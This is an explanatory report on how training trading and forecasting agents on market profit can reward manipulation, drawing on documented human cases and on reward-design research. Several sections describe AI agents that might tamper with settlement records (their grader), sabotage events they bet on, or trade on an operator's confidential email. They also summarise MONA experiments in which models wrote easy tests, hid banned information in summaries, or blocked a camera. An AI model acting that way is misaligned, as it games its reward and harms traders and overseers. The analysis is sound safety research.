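Training can avoid the problem by adjusting the forecast towards what happened without rewarding the AI for the forecast's influence on it. If the AI starts at 50%, the chance of a run is 47.6%, so its next forecast is 47.6%, and the forecasts settle near 10%. If it starts at 65%, they settle near 90%. Both final forecasts match the chance of a run, but the starting forecast determines whether that chance is low or high.

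In other cases, no accurate forecast exists. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, and the real chance then falls to 10%. Otherwise they crowd onto the road, and the chance rises to 90%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes making forecasts conditional on observed facts that come between the forecast and the outcome, such as the number of cars on the road. An accurate conditional forecast exists even in the traffic example, but ordinary proper scoring rules still generally fail to reward it.

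### Why a small trader has little reason to steer

An LMSR trader could try to profit by making a bank run more likely. Suppose b is 100, the price is an accurate 0.1, and depositors respond to the price as they would to the newspaper's forecast. A trader who moves the price to 0.9 makes a run 90% likely and expects to earn $176 if the price stays there. But a second trader can expect to earn the same amount by moving the price back to 0.1, and the first trader then expects to lose $176. Traders therefore gain from influencing the event only if their effect on the price lasts.

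The formula for a small trader is simple. Suppose a trader's forecast q has weight w in the price, and each point on the price adds a points to the event's probability. If the trader receives a Brier score, the best forecast differs from the resulting probability by

w a (q − 0.5).

In the example with p = 0.7 and a = 0.2, a forecaster who alone sets the price (w = 1) exaggerates by 5.3 points, while a trader with a weight of 1% exaggerates by only about 0.04 points. Steering the event benefits everyone who bet on the same side, but the trader alone bears the cost of misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets, where equilibrium prices are close to fixed points if every trader has little weight.

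That result is reassuring for a single agent in a busy market, but less so for copies of one model. If a firm trains 50 copies on their combined profit and each has a weight of 1%, together they have the same incentive as one trader with a weight of 50%.

Competition can also help outside a market. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers a decision-maker who asks experts what would happen under each possible choice. A lone expert can score better by recommending the most predictable choice instead of the best one. Hudson shows that if two experts compete in a zero-sum game, neither has a reason to influence the choice.

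These results assume that forecasters care only about their score or trading profit. Wüthrich and colleagues examine experts who also have a stake in the decision, such as a climate scientist with ties to a firm that builds flood barriers. If a city's spending is ℓ times the average forecast of n experts, the worst-case distortion is roughly proportional to

(γ/β)(ℓ²/n),

where γ measures the experts' combined outside stakes and β is the budget for paying them. Doubling the budget halves the distortion, but no finite budget removes it. An agent trained on the profit of a whole account could have exactly this kind of stake if the account also owns shares in the builder.

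### People who could influence what they bet on

At the end of Coinbase's earnings call on October 30, 2025, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Users of Kalshi and Polymarket had been betting on which words speakers would use during the call. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts the betting at $84,000, but most of that was trading volume on Kalshi, so it isn't what anyone won. Armstrong said that it was fun and had happened spontaneously, according to Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets*. The case shows how small c can be, since Armstrong settled the bets with a few seconds of speech.

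In a proven case from sport with a larger prize, the basketball player Jontay Porter left a game in March 2024 after three minutes, saying he felt ill. The National Basketball Association found that Porter had told a gambler about his health beforehand, and that somebody had then bet $80,000 to win $1.1 million on him performing poorly in several statistics. Those odds implied a chance of about 7%. The bookmaker froze the bet, and the league banned Porter for life. He later admitted in court that he had left games early so that gamblers could win.

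The CFTC's first manipulation case in a prediction market concerned George Santos, a former congressman who traded a contract on the State of the Union address. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* reports that the CFTC found Santos could influence the outcome and acted to affect the contract's price. He sold his No position at a profit and later agreed to give up about $17,500, pay an equal penalty and accept a three-year trading ban. Because he profited by selling, the case involves price manipulation as well as possible influence over the event.

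Several political candidates have bet much smaller amounts on their own campaigns. Videos from May 2025 appeared to show one candidate using Kalshi to trade on his own candidacy, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). Kalshi took back $246.36, fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years, according to Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026). Kalshi disciplined three more candidates in April 2026. The bets gave these candidates a motive to change their plans, but don't show that any of them did.

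Kalshi's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* against Mark Moran cites a rule that bars anyone with even slight influence on an outcome from trading on it, so Kalshi doesn't require proof that the trader changed the event. Moran was one of the people listed in a market on who would run for public office that year.

### Insider trading

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes informational risk, the misuse of confidential knowledge, from structural risk, the ability to influence the event. US commodities law is fairly permissive about trading on confidential knowledge. Under CFTC Rule 180.1, it is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used the information deceptively in breach of a duty to its source. Some exchanges are stricter. Kalshi suspended an editor for a YouTube channel who had bet on the contents of unreleased videos. Mondaq's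 *Know the Outcome Don't Trade* puts the editor's profit at $5,397.58 and the additional penalty at $15,000.

Insider trading can make a price more accurate, which is what a profit reward is supposed to encourage. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* that US authorities charged a soldier in 2026 with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on Polymarket contracts about the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The CFTC alleges that he used classified military intelligence, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*. It was the agency's first insider-trading complaint about event contracts. If he held the contracts until they paid, he bought them at about 8 cents on average. That price was far too low for an event already in preparation, and his purchases moved it in the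 right direction.

An accurate price can do harm by exposing a secret. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, which found 152 suspicious accounts that had placed large long-shot bets on military markets, won 97.2% of their bets on average and made $8 million in total. The win rate may exaggerate how much these traders knew if the group picked out accounts partly because they had won. One account bet on US military action in Iran hours before the bombing began, and two other traders copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. This copying is more telling than the win rate, because a foreign intelligence agency could have noticed the same signal.

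A language-model agent with access to its operator's email could trade on confidential information in the same way. Its forecasts would be very accurate, so a developer who checked only profit and accuracy would see no problem.

### Profiting from market stress

In financial markets, an agent might influence an event through trading alone. Suppose it owns 100,000 contracts that each pay $1 if a stock falls by 10% today. Selling the stock heavily costs the agent $3,000 but sets off other investors' automatic sell orders, raising the chance of a 10% fall from 2% to 6%. The contracts gain $4,000 in expected value, so the selling has an expected profit of $1,000.

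In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, as quoted in Treasury Today, warned that models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. The Bank also wrote that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use.

A year later, the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations of AI risks and studying with other countries how agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The planned tests focus on herding, in which many models trade the same way at once. Herding can cause a crash even if no model has learned to profit from one, so a model that passes such a test might still learn to cause stress deliberately.

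### What an agent would need

All of the documented cases above involve people. Which of their methods an agent could copy depends on what it can do besides trade.

| Access | Ways to influence an event |
|---|---|
| Trading only | Move a price that voters, depositors or managers act on; trigger other investors' forced sales |
| Messages or published forecasts | Exaggerate a forecast, spread a rumour, or persuade or bribe somebody who can decide the outcome |
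| Other tools | Delay a software release, cancel a booking, or withhold work that the event depends on |

An agent that can only trade can influence the event only if people react to the prices it moves. This may happen even in politics. Smart and colleagues cite research suggesting that polls can sway elections through bandwagon effects, and they consider a similar effect of market prices difficult to rule out. But many traders may compete to set the price in a market on a big election, so each has little influence on it. A trading agent has a better opportunity in a small internal market that managers watch closely.

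An agent that can send messages needs to reach only one person who can decide the outcome, and an agent with other tools may not need anyone. If a company lets the same agent write its software and trade on the launch date, the agent can bet against the launch and delay it with little effort. If the agent ever delayed the code while holding that bet, training on profit would reinforce the delay, even if the agent had an innocent reason for it. However, the reward might arrive months later, which makes the connection harder to learn.

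The simplest precaution is to stop agents from trading on events they can affect, as Kalshi's rule does for people. But the rule, applied literally, would exclude any agent whose trades move a price that others act on, so a developer would have to decide how much influence to allow. The developer would also have to protect the measurement or ruling that settles the contract, because an agent might be able to alter it without affecting the event itself.

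## Influencing how a bet is settled

A contract on a product launch pays based on a record of the launch, such as a notice on the company's website, rather than on the launch itself. Other contracts pay based on a quoted price, a thermometer reading, a news report or a vote. An agent that has bet on a late launch can therefore win by holding back the notice, which is often easier than delaying the launch and earns the same profit.

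As with influencing an event, the agent gains on average if N Δp > c, where Δp is the change in the probability that the record shows the result the agent bet on. This damages information more than a real delay would, because the closing price matches the notice but is wrong about the launch.

When developers train an agent on trading profit, the settlement record is its grader. An agent that alters the record is doing the same thing as a coding agent that changes the tests used to score its code.

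### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. They studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price after five minutes is at least as high as at the start. These contracts began trading on February 12, 2026, and a new one opens every five minutes, day and night.

Polymarket takes the two prices from an oracle, which is a data feed or voting procedure that a blockchain market uses to determine how an event came out. In this case, the oracle is a price feed from the Chainlink network. Several data firms each average Bitcoin's price across many exchanges. Computers in the network each take the median of those averages, and the network publishes the median of their results. Until August 6, Polymarket used a single reading at the start and another at the end.

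Combining so many exchanges gives less protection than it seems to, because traders who profit from price differences keep the exchanges' prices close together. A large order on Binance, the biggest exchange, soon moves prices on the others. Binance's price stays within a few basis points (hundredths of a percent) of Chainlink's. In half of the five-minute periods, Bitcoin moved by less than 6.6 basis points in total, so a small push at the end could change who won.

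### Signs of a push

Dai and colleagues divided each five-minute period into 30 ten-second slots and compared the last slot with the first 25, before and after the contract's launch. After the launch, net order flow on Binance (the gap between aggressive buying and selling, in either direction) was 50% higher in the last slot relative to the rest of the period. Price moves in that slot were 15% larger, and about a tenth of each move reversed within the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch. News usually has a lasting effect on the price, so the reversals suggest that many of the late orders were not based on news.

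The pattern was strongest in contracts where a push could most affect the outcome, the 6% or so still priced between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. In those contracts, the late rise in order flow was about 3.9 times as large as in the others, and a quarter of the price move reversed.

To identify individual cases, Dai and colleagues calculated

push intensity = |net order flow in the last slot| / median |net order flow in the first 25 slots|.

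They classed the top tenth of contracts, 1,613 out of 16,073, as manipulated. Net flow in the last slot averaged $1.7 million in these contracts and $68,000 in the rest. The ratio uses no information about the Polymarket price or who won.

The next table shows how often the less likely side won, both when a late push favoured it and in contracts without a large push.

| Price of the favourite, ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins with a push | Underdog wins in normal contracts |
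|---|---:|---:|
| 50–60 cents | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| 60–70 cents | 68.3% | 29.1% |
| 70–80 cents | 54.3% | 17.7% |
| 80–90 cents | 54.4% | 8.7% |
| 90–100 cents | 34.2% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that late orders decided bets, but weaker evidence of motive, because a large order moves the price whatever the trader's reason for placing it. Pushes also went in both directions about equally often. Even when the favourite was above 90 cents, half of the pushes supported it, although there was little to gain from doing so.

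### Who made the money

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate each wallet's profit. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 from them overall.

| Group | Wallets | Profit in manipulated contracts | Profit in normal contracts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classed as manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
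| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Retail and other traders | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

A rough calculation suggests that pushing the price could be profitable. In contracts with an upward push, the 821 wallets together held about 8,800 more Up than Down contracts by the end. If a push raises the chance of winning from 41% to 65%, those extra contracts gain about $2,100 in expected value. That gain would cover the loss from buying and reselling $1.7 million of Bitcoin unless the loss exceeded about 12 basis points.

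However, the rule selects wallets because they made money. Among 243,000 wallets, some would have done well in these contracts by luck, and lucky wallets would also tend to break even elsewhere, as the 821 did. The Binance records don't show who traded, so Dai and colleagues could not match the profitable wallets to the people who placed the late Bitcoin orders. They also did not subtract Polymarket's fees or any losses on Binance from the profits.

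### Could the late orders have been hedges?

A market maker who has sold Up contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. Such purchases might push the price without anyone intending to change the result. Dai and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting this explanation:

- When a contract is nearly certain to pay, its value barely changes with Bitcoin's price, so there is little to hedge. Yet pushes overturned about a third of the contracts in which the favourite was above 90 cents.
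- The market makers' positions built up steadily, but net order flow on Binance was close to zero for the first 215 seconds. Nearly all of it came at the very end.
- The market makers' combined position was only about 1,350 contracts. They could lose at most about $1,400, which hardly seems to justify a $1.7 million purchase.

The size of a Bitcoin purchase is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks, because hedging a contract just before it settles can also require a large purchase. With ten seconds left, a tiny move in Bitcoin can decide a contract that trades near 50 cents. If the remaining move is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the Bitcoin purchase that best offsets the risk of one contract is about 0.4/s dollars. In the 79 days before Polymarket changed its settlement rule, s was about 2.1 basis points, or 0.00021. At that value, the best hedge for 1,350 contracts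 would be about $2.6 million of Bitcoin.

Hedging on that scale would still make little commercial sense. At a trading cost of one basis point, each hedge would cost about $260, while all the market makers together earned an average of $215 per normal contract. Hedging also doesn't easily explain the nearly certain contracts, though the best hedge at 95 cents would still be about a quarter as large as at 50 cents. Much of the late trading was more likely deliberate pushing, but the evidence is indirect.

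### What happened when Polymarket averaged the price

On August 7, 2026, Polymarket replaced the single price readings with averages over the preceding 30 seconds, and on August 14 it extended the averaging period to 60 seconds. A trader who pushes Bitcoin up by 3 basis points for the last ten seconds now raises the settlement price by only half a basis point. To get the full effect, the trader would have to hold the price up for the whole minute while others sell.

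Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second rule. They used the same profit rule to select a new group of 921 wallets from the earlier period, then followed those wallets into the later one.

| Measure | May 20 – August 6 | August 14 – October 31 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Late order flow, compared with before the first contracts | +30% | +13% |
| Contracts with a large late push | 10.3% | 6.2% |
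| Underdog wins with a push, favourite above 90 cents | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Underdog wins in normal contracts, favourite above 90 cents | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Selected wallets still trading | 921 | 323 |
| Their profit in contracts with a large push | $7.4 million | $8,000 |
| Their profit in all contracts | $6.3 million | $0.4 million |

The drop from $7.4 million to $8,000 exaggerates the effect of averaging, because wallets selected for past success would probably have done worse in the next period anyway. When Dai and colleagues applied the same profit rule to the later period, counting only the 10% of contracts with the largest pushes over the full minute, they found 184 wallets with a combined profit of $1.1 million. Those wallets did not seem to be manipulating anything, since they earned even more in normal contracts. If selection alone can produce about $1 million, it probably explains only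 a minority of the earlier $7.4 million, even allowing for a fall of more than a third in the contract's trading volume.

The change in order flow is better evidence about motive. Averaging makes a late push less effective, but it doesn't stop anyone from buying Bitcoin, so traders seem to have stopped because the push was no longer profitable. However, averaging also means most contracts are decided earlier, which leaves market makers less to hedge in the last ten seconds, so the change in order flow cannot fully separate manipulation from hedging. A large late push still occurred in 6.2% of contracts even after averaging made it unprofitable, so many of the contracts classed as manipulated before averaging may have contained ordinary bursts of trading.

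Polymarket did not assign the new rule at random, and it changed the longer Bitcoin contracts at the same time, so there is no unchanged contract for comparison. But the late price moves, the reversals and the overturned favourites all disappeared at the same time. Dai and colleagues also looked for traders who had adapted by pushing the price throughout the last minute. A little order flow had moved earlier, but it wasn't concentrated in close contracts, and contracts with large pushes over the whole minute transferred no more money than others.

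### Longer contracts

A push matters only if the price is already close to the threshold. In the model that Dai and colleagues built, a share π of Bitcoin orders comes from traders who know which way the price should go, and the rest are random. After an even number of orders, n, a push can change the result only if purchases and sales are exactly balanced. The probability of that is

C(n, n/2) [(1 − π²)/4]^(n/2),

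where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of purchases and sales. If π is 0.3, the probability is 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and 3.5% after 30. A longer contract allows more orders before settlement, so a single push is less likely to decide it.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract, which started in October 2025 and used the same Chainlink prices, fits this prediction. Dai and colleagues compared trading at the quarter-hours, when the contract settled, with trading at other five-minute marks, and subtracted the gap that existed before the contract began. Late order flow rose by only 7%, and prices did not reverse afterwards. The contract was Polymarket's most heavily traded short-term cryptocurrency contract at the time, so a lack of money at stake doesn't explain the difference.

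In the model, manipulation also harms people who never encounter a manipulator. Bitcoin dealers who suspect that a late purchase is meant to push up the price will raise their prices less in response. The Bitcoin price then reflects less real information, and an Up contract is less likely to recover after an early fall in Bitcoin. In one example, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract with only a 47% chance of paying out.

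### Votes, maps, reports and sensors

Some bets can't be settled by a market price. For disputed results, Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA, whose token holders vote on what happened, and people with more tokens have more votes. In March 2025, a market on a mineral deal between the United States and Ukraine, with $7 million in trading, settled as Yes although nobody had confirmed a deal. Polymarket said the market had resolved too soon but denied that this was a "market failure", according to CryptoNewz (2025). It refused refunds, as Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports.

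There is much stronger evidence that the result was wrong than that the vote was manipulated. Cointelegraph traces the accusation of manipulation to a researcher's post on X, which said that one holder had used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. Even if that is true, the holder would have needed a third of the remaining votes for a majority. Honest voters can also disagree about what a question means. In December 2025, a $59 million market on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform that year went to a vote because the company had opened the platform only to a small group of testers, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

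In November 2025, a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad depended on a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. Under the rule reproduced by Struct, any red shading on one intersection by the deadline counted as a capture, even if Russia later lost control. 404 Media reports that the map briefly showed a Russian advance, which disappeared after the bet paid out.

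The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms an unauthorised edit but dates it to the night of November 15–16, US Eastern time. 404 Media places the apparent capture most of a day earlier, shortly before 10:48 UTC on November 15. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the institute removed the employee and that some bettors stood to make up to 33,000%, which implies a contract price of about 0.3 cents. A betting motive is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove one.

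Bettors have also tried to change a news report. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem, which mattered for a bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes death threats from people who wanted him to rewrite the report. The Washington Post reviewed a message that gave him 90 minutes to change it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fox News (2026) reports that one bettor offered another journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to make the change.

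The fourth case involves a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport, near Paris. Polymarket reportedly settled its Paris temperature bets on a single sensor there (Euronews, 2026). On April 6, 2026, the sensor's reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, although other sources showed different figures. One Polymarket user made almost €30,000 (Euronews, 2026). After a similar jump on April 15, another bet paid $21,398 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

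The French weather service, Météo-France, told DL News that it had filed a police complaint based on "physical findings" on an instrument and an analysis of its data. This is good evidence of tampering, but the method is less clear. When NPR (2026) covered the case in April, the claims that someone had used a lighter or a hairdryer were only theories from internet forums. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, citing weak integrity (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

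The rules of both the map and the weather bets allowed a brief false record to decide the outcome, because red shading had to appear only once and the temperature bets paid on the day's highest reading. If the temperature bets had used a 24-hour average instead, a 4°C spike lasting half an hour would have raised it by less than 0.1°C.

### Comparing the remedies

Settling the bet on the median of three thermometers would have made it much harder to manipulate, because someone would have had to heat two of them. A median helps less when the sources influence each other. Chainlink already took medians across many exchanges, but a large Binance order moved their prices together.

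Delaying settlement by a day would probably have exposed the map edit, if the rules let the exchange ignore a withdrawn record. It would not have helped with Bitcoin, because the price did cross the threshold. More accurate data would not have helped either, since an accurate feed also reports a price that somebody has manipulated. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* (2026) nevertheless says that its data is so accurate and reliable that no dispute window is necessary. Delays also tie up traders' money and give people more time to put pressure on a source. Fabian, for example, was still receiving threats five days after his report.

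The reliability of an appeal depends on who decides it. The UMA vote was itself a way to settle disputes, and a token holder who has bet on the result has a reason to vote dishonestly. Barring voters with a position would help if the exchange could identify them, but one person can use several wallets. A panel whose members have no bets might be more trustworthy, though it would be slower and people could threaten or bribe its members.

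Position limits reduce N, and so reduce the reward for any kind of tampering. In the earlier calculation, holders of 8,800 contracts gained about $2,100 from a push. With a combined limit of 500 contracts, they would gain about $120, which is less than the $170 they would lose to a one-basis-point cost on $1.7 million of Bitcoin. The limit has to cover all of a trader's accounts, and it also reduces what an honest researcher can earn.

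Dai and colleagues also mention randomising the closing time. If Polymarket used a single price from a random moment in the last minute, a ten-second push would have a one-in-six chance of covering that moment and having its full effect. If Polymarket averaged prices over that minute instead, the push would always have a sixth of its effect, which is usually too little to change the result. Averaging therefore seems better for prices, and CME already settles its hourly event contracts on an average over the last 30 seconds or the last minute.

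US law puts some of the responsibility on the exchange. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, an exchange licensed by the CFTC may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Dai and colleagues note that a CFTC staff advisory of March 2026, Staff Letter 26-08, reaffirmed this standard for event contracts. The word "readily" makes the standard a matter of degree, so an exchange could apply it by comparing how much a trader could gain from changing the record, given the position limit, with how much changing it would cost. A contract that settles on one thermometer looks poor on that test, even if the thermometer is very accurate.

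### When the settlement record is the grader

None of these cases is known to involve an AI agent, but an agent could learn settlement manipulation unusually easily from the Bitcoin contract. The contract settles 288 times a day, and the reward arrives seconds after the manipulation. Unlike with bluffing and price pushing, the agent wouldn't need other traders to respond in a particular way, because the payout is automatic and set by a formula. Even a myopic agent might learn to manipulate settlement if its reward for buying Bitcoin just before settlement included the contract's payout.

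If developers reward only the agent's profit on Polymarket, any money it loses trading Bitcoin on Binance to influence the settlement doesn't lower its reward. Rewarding the combined profit at least counts those losses.

A false record can also distort the training of an agent that didn't manipulate the outcome. Suppose a developer trains a forecaster on old Polymarket questions, including the one about the mineral deal. A forecast of 2% was reasonable, but because the recorded answer is Yes, its Brier penalty is 0.96, compared with 0.0004 for a forecast of 98%. Replacing the profit reward with a proper scoring rule doesn't help, because both rewards use the same wrong answer.

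Over many such questions, the forecaster might learn to predict tampering. If an event has probability p, and somebody will falsely record it with probability t when it doesn't happen, the best forecast of the record is

p + (1 − p)t.

If a town has a 1% chance of being captured and there is a 5% risk that a false map will show it as captured, a bet on its capture has about a 6% chance of winning. A 6% forecast is right for a bettor but six times too high for someone deciding whether to evacuate the town. Developers can reduce the problem by checking recorded answers against independent sources before training on them. This could have caught the mineral deal, map and thermometer cases, but not the Bitcoin pushes, because other exchanges would have confirmed the price.

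## Changing the reward and checking the orders

Only an exchange can calculate its settlement price as an average or change its fees. A developer who trains an agent to trade there must accept those rules, but can choose what earns a reward, which tools the agent has and which of its orders reach the market.

### Scoring the forecast instead of paying the profit

The simplest change is to reward the agent for its forecasts instead of its trades. The agent states a probability p, the developer waits for the outcome y (1 or 0), and the reward is a proper score such as −(p − y)². Several of the models trained on recorded markets learned this way.

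A formula from Gu and colleagues shows what the change removes. Suppose a Yes contract costs q and the agent buys 2(p − q) contracts, or sells if that number is negative. Without fees or price impact, its profit is

[(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the forecast's improvement on the market's Brier score. The rest is a bonus for disagreeing with the market. In the earlier example with a price of 0.5, a true probability of 0.6 and a forecast of 0.9, the forecast scores 0.08 worse than the market on average, but the bonus is 0.16, so the agent still makes 8 cents. A Brier reward leaves out the bonus. Gu and colleagues show that under the LMSR, the cost of price impact exactly cancels the equivalent bonus, which is why profit measures accuracy there.

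The bonus can make a poor forecaster profitable. In simulated bets based on one version of GPT-5.5, poor accuracy cost 15.4% of the money staked and the bonus added 32.2%, for a return of 16.8%. A developer selecting for profit would have kept this forecaster even though it was less accurate than the prices it bet against.

An agent that places no orders also can't gain from spoofing, price pushing, bluffing, fake volume, unrealistic fills or trading less to protect a cartel. If the developer sets the date of each forecast, the agent gains nothing by waiting either.

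The score can still reward good research. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a language model to search for news and forecast the same events on several dates. They prove that maximising a proper score minimises the sum of two gaps, one between the evidence available and the evidence the agent found, and one between what it found and the probability it stated. After training on 1,028 Polymarket events, the model's Brier score on later events improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (These scores add up the errors on all of an event's outcomes, so they are higher than the ones quoted earlier.)

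The proof assumes that no outcomes leak into the evidence. An agent can still gain from a faint leak under a Brier reward, though less than it would from a one-share bet.

A proper score does not stop the agent from influencing the event or its settlement. In the product-launch example, sabotage raised the ordinary Brier reward from 0.91 to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases in which a published forecast shifted the probabilities of five outcomes. On average, the forecast with the best expected score was a distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities. For Yes/No events, they can design scoring rules that keep this error small, but the stakes then vary enormously with the probability, so an AI trained on such a rule might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%.

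### Choosing a scoring rule and keeping it proper

All proper scoring rules have the same best answer, but models can learn different things from them in limited training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on 7,076 questions with five rules, then tested them on 965 others. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

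| Scoring rule used as the reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta, weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta, weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Every rule helped, but the one that concentrates its stakes near 50% helped least, perhaps because it rewards a model little for distinguishing 3% from 10%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences between the others may be due to chance.

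The training algorithm matters more. A popular method called GRPO samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested GRPO with a logarithmic reward on simulated events with known probabilities. The model learned to answer 1% whenever the true probability was below 50% and 99% whenever it was above. Its calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 when they left out the division by the standard deviation.

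Ye and colleagues give a formula for the distortion. If the scores of the sampled answers have standard deviation σ₁ when the event happens and σ₀ when it doesn't, the model learns to report about

(p/σ₁) / [p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀]

instead of p. If p is 0.7 and σ₀ is twice σ₁, the target becomes 0.82. Under the logarithmic rule, more confident answers make σ₀ larger relative to σ₁, so the error feeds on itself. A developer could easily miss this, because both versions were right equally often when Bereket and Leskovec counted any answer above 50% as a Yes.

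The main drawback of a scoring reward is having to wait for outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that market prices give more frequent feedback but contain traders' errors. If the reward scored forecasts against a later price, an agent that can trade would also have a reason to move that price.

### Paying for one trade at an earlier price

A developer who wants to keep profit as the reward can allow one trade per question, require the agent to hold it until settlement, and calculate the profit from a price recorded before the agent did anything in the market.

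The first two conditions prevent resale, so the agent can't sell to traders it has misled, but it can still mislead traders before it buys. For example, it could place large false sell orders, wait for the price to fall from 50 to 47 cents, then buy 100 contracts and hold them, saving $3. Using the earlier price removes that gain. It also removes the usual reason for cartel members to trade less, because a larger order no longer gets the agent a worse price. However, the agent could still place small orders out of habit.

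The developer must also choose when the agent trades. Otherwise, like trader A in the two-coin example, the agent would earn more by delaying its only trade until others have revealed what they know.

At a fixed price, the agent still has a reason to exaggerate its stated probability. Suppose it believes the probability is 0.6, the recorded price is 0.5, and a formula turns its stated probability p into a purchase of 2(p − 0.5) contracts. Its expected profit keeps rising as p increases, even above 0.6. The developer can correct this by charging the average of the recorded price and p for every contract, which imitates price impact.

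| Stated probability | Contracts | Expected profit at the recorded price | Expected profit with the added charge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 cents | 1 cent |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 8 cents | −8 cents |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 cents | −15 cents |

The charge equals the bonus in Gu's formula, so the corrected profit is simply the improvement in Brier score.

Several hacks still work under this reward. The recorded price may be out of date, in which case the agent would be rewarded for a trade nobody would have accepted at that price. News races and arbitrage still earn reward because both exploit prices that existed before the agent acted. Leaks, sabotage and false settlement records earn as much as before.

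The agent also gets no practice at selling early, splitting a large order or reacting to new prices. These skills can be valuable. In Gu's live test on Kalshi, a program adjusted its positions every two hours as forecasts and prices changed. It turned $200 into $360.67 in 26 days, a return of 80%. Leaving out the three best and three worst trades reduces the return to 24%, so a few trades produced much of the gain.

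### Crediting each action with its own result

Myopic credit gives an action no share of later rewards, so a false order gets no credit for the sale it makes profitable.

In the earlier example, where an agent pushes the price from a correct 0.5 to 0.8, a myopic agent's reward for buying is the average loss of $22.3 at settlement. If other traders then push the price to 0.85, the agent can still earn a reward by selling to them, but the purchase gets no credit for that sale. The agent therefore learns to sell overpriced contracts, which corrects the price, but not to push the price up first. It doesn't learn to bluff or wait either, because the profit from both comes from a later trade.

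When calculating the immediate reward, the developer should value each trade at settlement. If the reward is the change in the account's value at current market prices, the same push earns an instant reward of $19.3, because the 138.6 contracts cost $91.6 and are worth $110.9 at the new price of 0.8.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested myopic credit outside finance. To help agents plan, they added an approval score that rates how useful an action looks for the rest of the task without waiting to see its results. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

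- A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With myopic credit, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then approved or rejected them from the summaries. In the data, nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly. The ordinarily trained model hid it in the tone of its summaries. The myopic model did not use it.
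- An agent in a simple grid could block a camera and get paid twice for pushing boxes into a hole. Only agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this.

The camera is the closest match to a trading agent that tampers with a settlement source. Interfering with an event also often takes more than one step. An agent that bets against a launch and later delays the code gets no credit for the delay if the payout is credited to the bet. Myopic credit doesn't help if one action both changes the outcome and collects the payout. It also doesn't affect leaks, news races, arbitrage or payments for trading volume, which can all pay immediately.

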